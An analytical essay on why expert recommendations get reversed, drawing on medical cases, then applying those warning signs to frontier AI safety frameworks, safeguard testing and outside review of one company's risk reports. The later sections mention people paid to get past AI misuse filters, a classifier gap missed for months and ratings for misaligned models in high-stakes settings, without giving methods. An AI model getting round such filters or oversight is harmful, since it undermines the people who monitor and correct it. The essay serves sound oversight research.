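A doctor can't tell from an average failure rate which recommendations to distrust. The level of evidence helps a little, since American heart societies later changed or dropped their opinion-based advice more often than advice backed by several trials. Researchers and critics have pointed to other warning signs. Some have statistical support from comparisons of many recommendations with and without the warning sign. Others are supported only by cases in which the warning sign seems to explain why experts were wrong, and these can show how a mistake happens but not how often.

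### Strong advice on weak evidence

*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined whether panels make more discordant recommendations, meaning strong ones on weak evidence, when they work by consensus. It covered 2,528 recommendations from 12 American cardiology guidelines and 69 American Society of Clinical Oncology guidelines. The organisations that issued them label recommendations as consensus-based or evidence-based. The labels exaggerate the difference, because every panel has to read the evidence and agree on what it means. But the organisations tell panels to use the evidence-based approach when the evidence is good enough and consensus when it isn't.

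Consensus panels therefore have weaker evidence to begin with. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked only at recommendations based on evidence the panels had rated as low quality.

| Guidelines and approach | Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Strong | Strong ones that favoured intervening | Strong without an accepted reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiology, consensus | 200 | 115 (58%) | 98% | 111 (56%) |
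| Cardiology, evidence-based | 304 | 117 (38%) | 81% | 95 (31%) |
| Cancer, consensus | 292 | 92 (32%) | 83% | 72 (25%) |
| Cancer, evidence-based | 112 | 30 (27%) | 60% | 10 (9%) |

The last column leaves out strong recommendations that fit one of GRADE's five exceptions, such as a life-threatening emergency. Only four of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in cardiology fit an exception.

The cardiology result is fairly solid. The odds of a strong recommendation were about twice as high under consensus (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). In the cancer guidelines, the raw percentages are close, with an odds ratio of only about 1.3. Yao and colleagues got 2.9 after adjusting for differences between guidelines, but the interval is 1.1 to 7.8, so the size of the cancer effect is very uncertain.

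The researchers suspect that panels are less disciplined when they can call a recommendation "consensus". Another possibility is that panels use consensus for advice that is too obvious to study. One of the paper's examples of an unjustified strong recommendation is that doctors should calculate a patient's surgical risk and discuss it with the patient before a heart valve procedure. A trial seems unlikely to overturn that advice. The researchers did not check how many of the strong recommendations were this obvious.

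The study also didn't follow the recommendations over time. It is good evidence that consensus panels give firmer advice than their evidence supports, but it does not establish that such advice fails more often. A connection is plausible, though, because once a panel has told every doctor to use a treatment, it becomes harder to run a trial in which half the patients go without it, so a mistake may take longer to discover.

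If a panel favors intervening so heavily that 98% of its strong but poorly supported recommendations are to do something, most of the mistakes among them will be treatments that patients didn't need.

Panels can avoid overconfidence. UpToDate, an online reference for doctors, made 4,335 recommendations based on low-quality evidence, and only 8.4% of them were strong, according to an earlier study that Yao and colleagues cite. Another study found that 53% of 302 such recommendations from the World Health Organization were strong.

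### Heart rhythm drugs and a misleading surrogate

The standard example of a surrogate outcome that misled experts is the suppression of extra heartbeats with drugs after a heart attack. The extra beats were a risk factor for death, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues noted in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Doctors reasoned that if extra beats could set off a fatal rhythm, removing them should save lives.

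Nobody had good evidence for the last step, that suppressing the beats helped patients. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had tested this, but Wiki Journal Club, a site that summarises clinical trials, describes them as too small to be conclusive. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a different and more dangerous rhythm problem, safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, according to the review *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

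The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested the theory under favourable conditions because it randomised only patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had already suppressed.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Rhythm disturbances killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

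Non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a smaller or more cautious study that counted non-fatal rhythm problems, for example, might have found nothing wrong. The drugs seem to have made heart attacks and abnormal rhythms deadlier without making them more frequent, and when the trial ended nobody knew why.

The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 and continued with a third drug, moricizine. They later stopped that trial too, because more patients were dying on it.

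Flecainide now carries a warning against its use in people who have had a heart attack. Doctors often avoid it in other kinds of heart disease too, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this applies the CAST result too broadly. CAST enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack. It didn't test the drug in people with, for example, thickened heart muscle or stable coronary artery disease. Caution may still be right for those patients, but like the original practice, it relies on extrapolation from other people.

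CAST is only one case, and some surrogates are reliable. Trials have confirmed that many drugs for lowering blood pressure also prevent strokes. The extra heartbeats in CAST predicted death accurately, but this did not show that they caused it, or that a drug that removed them would have no other effects.

### Hormone therapy and the women who chose it

Doctors first prescribed oestrogen to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause, which it does well. They later came to believe that it also protected the heart. American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, a progestin. This use rested on the assumption that the pills would reduce heart disease, dementia and other problems as well as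 treating menopause, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

The belief that hormones protect women from heart disease had far more evidence behind it than the one about extra heartbeats. A 1998 analysis pooled many observational studies and found about a third less heart disease among women who took hormones. The treatment also improved cholesterol levels, and experiments on primates suggested that it protected the heart. Agreement among several kinds of evidence is usually reassuring, but none of this evidence came from a large trial that counted heart attacks in healthy women.

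The Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, ran that trial. Between 1993 and 1998 it randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a tablet of oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it in 2002, about three years early. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reported the main results as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.29 means events occurred at a 29% higher rate with hormones.

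| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Change per 10,000 women per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 8 more |
| Bowel cancer | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 5 fewer |

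The extra risk to any one woman was small, and hormones did not change the overall death rate during the trial. But women were taking the tablets to prevent heart disease, and the trial found no sign that the tablets prevented it.

The observational studies probably went wrong partly because women who took hormones tended to be better educated and healthier than women who didn't, so they would have had fewer heart attacks anyway. A review of studies published up to December 2000, summarised in *observational studies adjusting for socioeconomic status and lifestyle show no association*, found that the apparent protection vanished in studies that took account of wealth and habits.

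That explains why the observational studies found a false benefit, but not why they missed the harm. In the trial, the risk of heart disease rose most in the first year. The epidemiology article *Point* explains that many observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, often for years. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were therefore likely to be missing from the group of current users. When researchers sorted women in the Initiative's own observational study by how long they had taken hormones, the results agreed with the trial.

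Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002, including among younger women, and the FDA began requiring new warnings in 2003. *The Women's Health Initiative Randomized Trials and Clinical Practice* (Manson, Crandall and colleagues, 2024) gives a later estimate of 1.18 for coronary heart disease, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.45. The trial therefore no longer clearly shows that this combination causes heart disease, but it still does not support the claim that the combination prevents it.

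Age also turned out to matter. The women in the trial averaged 63, whereas American women typically reach menopause at about 51. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2007) explored whether the effect depends on when a woman starts, and researchers have revisited the question several times. Shaughnessy (2026), in *Estrogen Replacement Therapy Does Not Increase Cardiovascular Risk*, summarises a 2025 reanalysis of women who had hot flushes or night sweats. For oestrogen alone, the reanalysis found the following hazard ratios for heart attacks, strokes and related events.

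| Age at the start of the trial | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 59 | 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35) |
| 60 to 69 | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.90) |
| 70 and over | 1.95 (1.06 to 3.59) |

Only the oldest group had a clear increase. The confidence intervals overlap, so the trend is less certain than it looks, and the result for women in their fifties is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. For the combined tablet, Manson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between age groups in the relative effect on cardiovascular disease, but younger women had a lower absolute risk. Across all the serious outcomes the trial tracked, the tablet caused about 12 extra events a year per 10,000 women in their fifties and 38 per 10,000 in their seventies.

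Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reports a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 on hormones had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death. This finding doesn't show the protection that doctors promised in the 1990s.

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers of hormone therapy to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. For pills and other products that act on the whole body, information about heart disease and breast cancer stays elsewhere in the label, which now suggests considering treatment for women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. The first six revised labels followed in February 2026. In October the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended hormone therapy for many women with hot flushes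 and night sweats (CBS News, *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms*).

The FDA reasoned that the warnings had frightened off women who would benefit. By its figures, about 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, and roughly a third of women around that age have moderate to severe hot flushes, which would be about 14 million people. Only about 2 million received a prescription for these hormones, though some of the others did not want them or could not safely take them.

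Critics thought the FDA had relied on opinion. Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that the agency had used an informal expert panel instead of a formal advisory committee. They quoted nine former members of the trial's safety board, who wrote that "no panelist expressed an opposing view". The scientific case for treating younger women's symptoms may well be sound, since Manson, who helped lead the original research, also supports it, but a panel whose members already agree is a poor way to test that case.

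The Women's Health Initiative overturned the claim that hormones prevent heart disease, and no later analysis has restored it. Doctors and regulators then applied the result to a different question, whether younger women should take hormones to relieve menopausal symptoms. A medical reversal can be right about the practice it tested and still lead people to abandon uses they should have kept.

### Peanut avoidance as a precaution

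In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to babies at high risk of allergy until the age of three. The idea was that a baby who was never exposed to peanuts could not become allergic to them. James Baker, who directs a food allergy centre at the University of Michigan, calls this "a knee-jerk response" in Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025). The Academy later withdrew the advice because research found that avoidance gave no protection.

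Avoiding peanuts seemed like a precaution that would cause a little inconvenience at worst, because babies do not need them. Researchers then noticed that peanut allergy was much rarer among children in Israel, where babies often ate a puffed peanut snack called Bamba, than in Britain, where parents commonly avoided peanuts.

That comparison had the same weakness as the early hormone studies, because Israeli and British families differ in many ways. The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial removed the problem by randomising about 640 babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy, aged 4 to 11 months, either to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them. By the age of five, peanut allergy was about 80% less common among those who ate peanut products. Among babies whose skin tests already showed some sensitivity, 35% of those who avoided peanuts became allergic, compared with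 10% of those who ate them.

LEAP found in 2015 that avoiding peanuts had increased the risk of peanut allergy in the children it was meant to protect. American experts issued interim guidance that year, and their full guidelines in 2017 recommended introducing peanuts to many babies at four to six months.

It is less clear how much the new advice has helped the whole population. A 2025 study in *Pediatrics* compared the medical records of about 125,000 American children up to age three from three periods. epocrates' *Early allergen introduction linked to decline in pediatric food allergy rates* (2025) gives the share with a peanut allergy.

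| Period | Children | With peanut allergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new guidance | 38,594 | 0.79% |
| After the 2015 guidance | 46,680 | 0.53% |
| After the 2017 guidelines | 39,594 | 0.45% |

Peanut allergy fell by 43% from the first period to the last, so about one fewer child in 300 had it. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives a fall of 27.2% in its summary of the same study, but that figure doesn't match the table for either of the later periods.

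Hugh Sampson, an allergy specialist at Mount Sinai in New York, supports early feeding but doubts that it explains the decline. He told Allergic Living that two larger and more rigorous studies, in Australia and Sweden, found no significant fall in peanut allergy after similar changes in advice. Better diagnosis may also have reduced the number of children mistakenly labeled allergic.

Other figures support Sampson's doubts. The researchers didn't know what the children ate. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of parents said they had introduced peanuts before seven months, and even if all of those babies got LEAP's full 80% protection, that would cut peanut allergy by only about 14%. About 59% had introduced peanuts by the age of one, which could account for a fall of up to 47%, but only if feeding a baby peanuts at eleven months works as well as at five. Milk allergy also fell by 45%, although the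 2017 guidelines were about peanuts, which suggests that something else changed too.

None of this undermines LEAP, a randomised trial that found a very large effect. It is still uncertain how much difference the advice makes when doctors and parents follow it only partly. In 2020, just 29% of paediatricians followed the guidelines in full.

The case shows that caution is not always the safer mistake, which is easy to miss because most of the poorly supported advice that Yao and colleagues found favoured treatment. Here the mistaken advice was to avoid something. Experts assumed that a precaution could not do harm, so it seemed not to need a trial.

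### Beta-blockers after care had changed

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and good trials supported their use from the start. In the 1982 Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, 7.2% of heart attack survivors taking propranolol died over about two years, compared with 9.8% of those on placebo. Guidelines later recommended beta-blockers for most survivors, and doctors prescribed them for decades.

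Meanwhile, the rest of the treatment changed. Doctors now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours, which limits the scarring where dangerous heart rhythms begin. Patients go home with statins and better anti-clotting drugs. Sensitive blood tests also detect small heart attacks that doctors in 1982 would have missed. The typical survivor today therefore has a healthier heart and a lower risk of dying, so beta-blockers have fewer deaths to prevent.

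Four large trials reported in 2024 and 2025 mostly excluded people with badly weakened hearts, for whom the benefit of beta-blockers is well established. Doctors usually measure the heart's strength by its ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat. A value of 50% or more is roughly normal.

| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome with and without beta-blockers | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
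| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | 50% or more | 7.9% and 8.3% | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 | Above 40% | 22.5 and 21.7 events per 1,000 patients a year | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | 40% or more | 14.2% and 16.3% | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
| ABYSS (2024) | 3,698 | 40% or more | 21.1% and 23.8% | 1.16 for stopping (1.01 to 1.33) |

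REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT found no benefit from starting a beta-blocker after a heart attack, but BETAMI-DANBLOCK, in Norway and Denmark, did. It counted a wider range of events than the other two, including strokes and unplanned procedures on the heart's arteries. Most of the benefit came from fewer new heart attacks, and death rates were almost the same with and without the drug.

ABYSS tested whether patients who had been stable on a beta-blocker for years could safely stop, and did not show that they could. Most of the extra events among those who stopped were hospital admissions for heart problems. Patients and doctors knew who had stopped, which may have affected decisions about admission. Still, stopping a drug may be risky for patients who already take it, even if it isn't worth starting in new patients.

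Researchers later pooled individual patients' data from several of the trials of starting beta-blockers. Among 17,801 people with an ejection fraction of 50% or more, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not on them. Among 1,885 people with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%, beta-blockers reduced the rate of these events by about a quarter, with a confidence interval of 3% to 42%.

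This is at most a partial reversal. Routine treatment now looks no better than no treatment for people whose hearts still pump normally, but it probably does help people with mildly weakened hearts. The original advice was right for the patients of 1982, and a reviewer who checked only the quality of the evidence behind it would have found little to criticise.

A sound trial can go out of date when patients' risk of death falls. Propranolol reduced deaths from 9.8% to 7.2%, a relative reduction of about 27%, which saved one life for every 38 people treated. In REDUCE-AMI, about 4% of patients without a beta-blocker died over three and a half years. Even if the drug still cut deaths by 27%, doctors would have to treat more than 90 people to save one. If reopened arteries have also removed some of the problem the drug corrects, the relative benefit will have shrunk too, and side effects such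 as tiredness could outweigh it.

### Financial conflicts of interest

People who gain from a treatment tend to judge it more favourably. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. In the *BMJ* in 2020, Nejstgaard and colleagues reported that guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 26% more likely to favour the treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. When they added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews, the estimate was still 26% and the interval no longer included zero.

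The evidence for this feature is therefore statistical, but it is about favourable conclusions, not later reversal. Causation may also run both ways, since companies like to hire experts who already believe in their products.

Money does not appear to be the main explanation in the four cases. It did play a part in hormone therapy, where court documents showed that the manufacturer Wyeth had paid a company to draft journal articles that academics then published under their own names. Makers of the heart rhythm drugs also had sales to protect. But nobody made much money from telling parents to avoid peanuts, and the beta-blockers in the recent trials are cheap generic drugs.

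Conflicts of interest can also affect decisions to correct earlier advice. The FDA had hormone warnings discussed by one of its new "expert panels". Critics point out in Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* that members of these panels do not have to disclose their interests. The agency said it had also reviewed the scientific literature, but a person familiar with its plans told reporters that this review was essentially an opinion article in the journal *JAMA*, according to ABC 17 News. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, wrote the article with three others and disclosed royalties from a book with a chapter on hormone therapy. The royalties give him a stake in the article's argument, though they do not make it wrong.

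Experts can also have a professional stake in a treatment even when they receive no payment. Specialist journals stayed favourable to vitamin E much longer than general ones. A doctor who has prescribed a drug for twenty years also has reasons other than money to hope it works.

### What failures cannot show

CAST, hormone therapy and peanut avoidance became famous because experts were wrong. Cases chosen for that reason can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and a feature they share may be just as common among practices that succeeded. Testing whether a feature predicts failure requires comparing how often it occurs in both groups.

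Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, 200 of which fail, and 160 of those failures relied on a surrogate outcome. To tell whether relying on a surrogate predicts failure, we also need to know how many of the 800 successes relied on one.

| Successes that also relied on a surrogate | Failure rate with a surrogate | Failure rate without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
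| 160 of 800 | 160 of 320 (50%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

Surrogates do not predict failure in the first row and predict it very well in the second, but someone who studied only the 200 failures would see the same thing in both.

Hindsight is also a problem, because once a trial has refuted a practice, it is easy to find fault with the earlier evidence, and several explanations may fit. The reversal on hormone therapy could be explained by healthier women choosing treatment, reliance on cholesterol as a surrogate, commercial promotion, or doctors extending a good treatment for symptoms to a new purpose. The trial's result doesn't show how much each contributed.

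The cases are still useful for deciding what to check, because each describes a specific way in which experts' reasoning can fail.

### A checklist for any field

These questions apply to any recommendation that rests mainly on expert agreement. A yes to any of them is a reason to examine the recommendation more closely or test it sooner. Nobody has validated the list as a whole, so the number of yeses does not give a probability of failure.

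1. Does the recommendation lack support from several good trials? The support for this feature is statistical. In cardiology, panels more often changed or dropped such recommendations, although a small comparison of British guidelines did not find the same pattern.
2. Is the recommendation firmer than its evidence? Statistics show that consensus panels in cardiology do this more often, but not that the resulting advice fails more often.
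3. Did the supporting studies measure a surrogate instead of the outcome that matters? The support here comes from cases, above all CAST.
4. Did the people who adopted the measure already differ from those who didn't? This also comes from cases. Hormone therapy is the clearest, and it shows that a large number of studies is no protection if they all share the same bias.
5. Did experts assume that the measure itself could do no harm? The support is a single case, peanut avoidance.
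6. Have conditions changed since the studies took place? The support is again a single case, beta-blockers, and the newer trials only partly reversed the advice.
7. Have people extended the measure beyond the group or purpose for which researchers tested it? The support comes from cases. Doctors extended hormone therapy from symptoms to prevention, then extended the warnings from older women to younger ones.
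8. Do the people who recommend the measure gain from its adoption? Statistics link financial interests to favourable conclusions, but not to later reversal.

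## Whether frontier AI safety frameworks share those features

An AI safety framework contains many measures, from capability thresholds to misuse filters, and companies differ in which ones they adopt. The results below for the eight warning signs from medicine are therefore rough.

| Warning sign | Verdict for AI frameworks |
| --- | --- |
| No support from several good trials | Shared |
| Advice firmer than its evidence | Partly shared |
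| Surrogates in place of the outcomes that matter | Shared |
| Evidence from adopters who already differed from non-adopters | Not shared so far |
| An assumption that the measure can do no harm | Partly shared |
| Conditions that have changed since the studies | Shared |
| Use beyond the tested group or purpose | Shared |
| Recommenders who gain from adoption | Shared |

"Shared" means only that the frameworks have the feature, not that their safeguards are likely to fail.

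### Agreement in place of evidence

About one in seven cardiology recommendations rests on the best kind of evidence, but no safeguard against an AI catastrophe does, because nobody has outcome data for such safeguards. Many measures in AI frameworks rest instead on experts' agreement that they are sensible, and two surveys show how strong that agreement is.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do and, on average, agreed with every one. About 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit it, restrict how people use it, and have testers attack it to find weaknesses.

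The survey's respondents judged what companies should do, not whether each practice prevents harm. They could approve of all 50 practices, so their answers give little help to a company that can adopt only ten. The 41 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. However, respondents from AI companies agreed with the practices more, on average, than those from universities and civil society, so the support did not come simply from outsiders prescribing burdens for other people.

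Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked more useful questions in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They gave 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure, a list of 27 measures and asked which would reduce particular risks and were technically feasible. The experts also chose their preferred combination of measures. Three measures had the most support: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Each received more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk, and more than 40% of the experts included each in their combination. These answers were still predictions, because none of the experts could have observed an audit preventing a catastrophe.

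In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but they note that many also include practices that Schuett's respondents supported. A company can thus earn a higher score by promising to do what experts agree it should do. A high score then looks like a sign of safety, although nobody in this process has measured whether the practices reduce harm.

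SaferAI's researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that a company's documents may not match its behaviour. Medicine's checklist for guideline quality has a similar limit, because a panel can follow every step and still give bad advice. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) also treats the effectiveness of frontier AI safety frameworks in practice as uncertain.

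Relying on opinion is more worrying for some measures than for others. Testing a model before release is partly a way to gather evidence, so demanding strong evidence before testing would be circular. A misuse filter is more like a drug, in that it is meant to produce a specific benefit, has side effects, and might not work. The same is true of a capability threshold, which can be too high to protect anyone or so low that it wastes effort.

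### Vague promises and confident conclusions

Cardiology consensus panels often gave firm advice on weak evidence, whereas AI companies more often make vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

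The researchers also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks, such as filters and security | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
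| All 65 criteria | 54% | 18% |

Most companies could greatly improve their governance just by copying a competitor. But a company that borrowed everyone's best ideas would still do badly on risk analysis, and worse there than in any other area. Risk analysis should explain why meeting a threshold keeps risk acceptably low, and missing evidence weakens it more than any other part of a framework.

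The scores depend heavily on SaferAI's criteria. SaferAI expected AI companies to offer assurances like those of much older industries, and its researchers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Three of them, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, had also helped to design the risk management approach that the criteria follow, so a low score partly reflects differences between a company's approach and SaferAI's. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment. The quotations are easier to verify than the percentages, and they support the main complaint.

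METR's comparison quotes OpenAI's promise not to deploy highly capable models until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In its current policy, Anthropic expects to keep misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons unlikely, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape". Anthropic's published safety goals are "not hard commitments". Given how little anyone knows, this wording is more honest than a medical panel's unqualified recommendation.

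Hedging can also make a commitment empty. Under GRADE, a conditional recommendation still names a specific action, such as offering a drug to most patients, and hedges only the panel's confidence, so a trial can still show that the drug doesn't work. A company that says it "may consider" pausing has hedged the action itself, and no observation could show that statement to be wrong.

Firm wording appears more often in companies' conclusions about their own models, such as the danger ratings in Anthropic's regular risk reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, reports that Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous risk report. Anthropic had also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that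 it had missed for eleven months.

That correction is one of the closest things in AI safety to a medical reversal, because new facts overturned a published conclusion. But those facts were about whether the safeguard was fully in place, not whether it prevents harm when it is. The overconfidence was in the risk rating, not the policy, so frontier AI safety frameworks only partly share this warning sign.

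### Tests that may not carry over

Companies rely almost entirely on surrogates, since a capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not the harm people do with it. They also keep changing the models they test. Better heart attack care took decades to weaken the case for beta-blockers, but Anthropic found within a year that parts of its first policy no longer suited its tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have since saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

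A safeguard test can go out of date in the same way. Suppose 500 testers fail to get past a filter in March. By September, the company may have a more capable model and a revised filter, and attackers may be using newer AI tools, so the March result would no longer describe the current situation. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly address this because each one reassesses the models and safeguards.

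Companies also apply results from the attackers they can test to the attackers they fear. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its filters, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that finds them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The comparison is useful evidence about attackers like the bounty hunters. But Anthropic also wants to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, and any claim about them is an extrapolation because it cannot recruit them for a test.

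Companies first wrote frontier AI safety frameworks as voluntary internal policies, and lawmakers later built them into regulation. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They conclude that current frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Fines could even weaken the frameworks by encouraging companies to promise less.

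Anthropic and OpenAI have partly separated the two purposes by publishing other documents about their legal duties. Doctors extended hormone therapy from treating symptoms to preventing heart disease without checking whether it worked for that. Lawmakers have similarly extended AI frameworks to a new purpose, although disclosure rules are much easier to withdraw than a drug's effects are to reverse.

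### Biased comparisons and harmless precautions

Doctors misjudged hormone therapy partly because the women who chose it were already healthier. No one has made this mistake with AI safety frameworks, but only because no one has compared the harm caused by companies with strong and weak frameworks. Any such comparison will have the same problem. Anthropic and Cohere had the highest and lowest scores in SaferAI's assessment, but they build different models for different customers. If one had fewer serious incidents, the difference might have little to do with its framework.

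Frontier AI safety frameworks partly share the assumption that precautions are harmless. METR's comparison lists nine elements that the frameworks have in common, and none is a check on whether the safeguards themselves do damage. Anthropic does promise to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, but that judgment is about the model and wouldn't reveal, for example, that a filter was blocking vaccine research or that staff had become careless because they trusted the filter.

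Companies have thought harder about the downsides of pausing. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Avoiding peanuts harmed the children it was meant to protect, so it is reasonable to ask whether a pause could backfire too. But researchers tested peanut avoidance in a trial, whereas Anthropic's claim is a prediction by a company with a commercial interest in not pausing.

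### Companies that judge themselves

Medical panels often include people who have taken money from drug companies. In frontier AI, the company that makes the product writes the safety policy, applies it and judges the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. The same two people approve the risk reports, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, by far the highest score. The median score was zero, and seven of the twelve companies got zero for internal audit.

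A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how self-assessment can mislead. The dispute concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach if its rate of progress doubles, meaning it makes two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

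In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and found that version less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

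In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told US financial regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it had relied on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had reported in a system card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's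 research is heading.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any realistic error in such an estimate. "Not yet" was defensible as arithmetic, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to the threshold. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory, so the wording favoured the company, as one would expect from a conflict of interest. One case can't establish a pattern, and this one doesn't show that anyone chose the wording for commercial reasons.

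Outside review helped here, but Anthropic limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted material, much as patients trust a panel that has read studies they haven't seen.

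The terms of other reviews varied. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay before the model's September release, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic could also veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they expected different terms in future. A drug company's favourable trials would be less convincing if it could veto publication of unfavourable ones, even if it never did.

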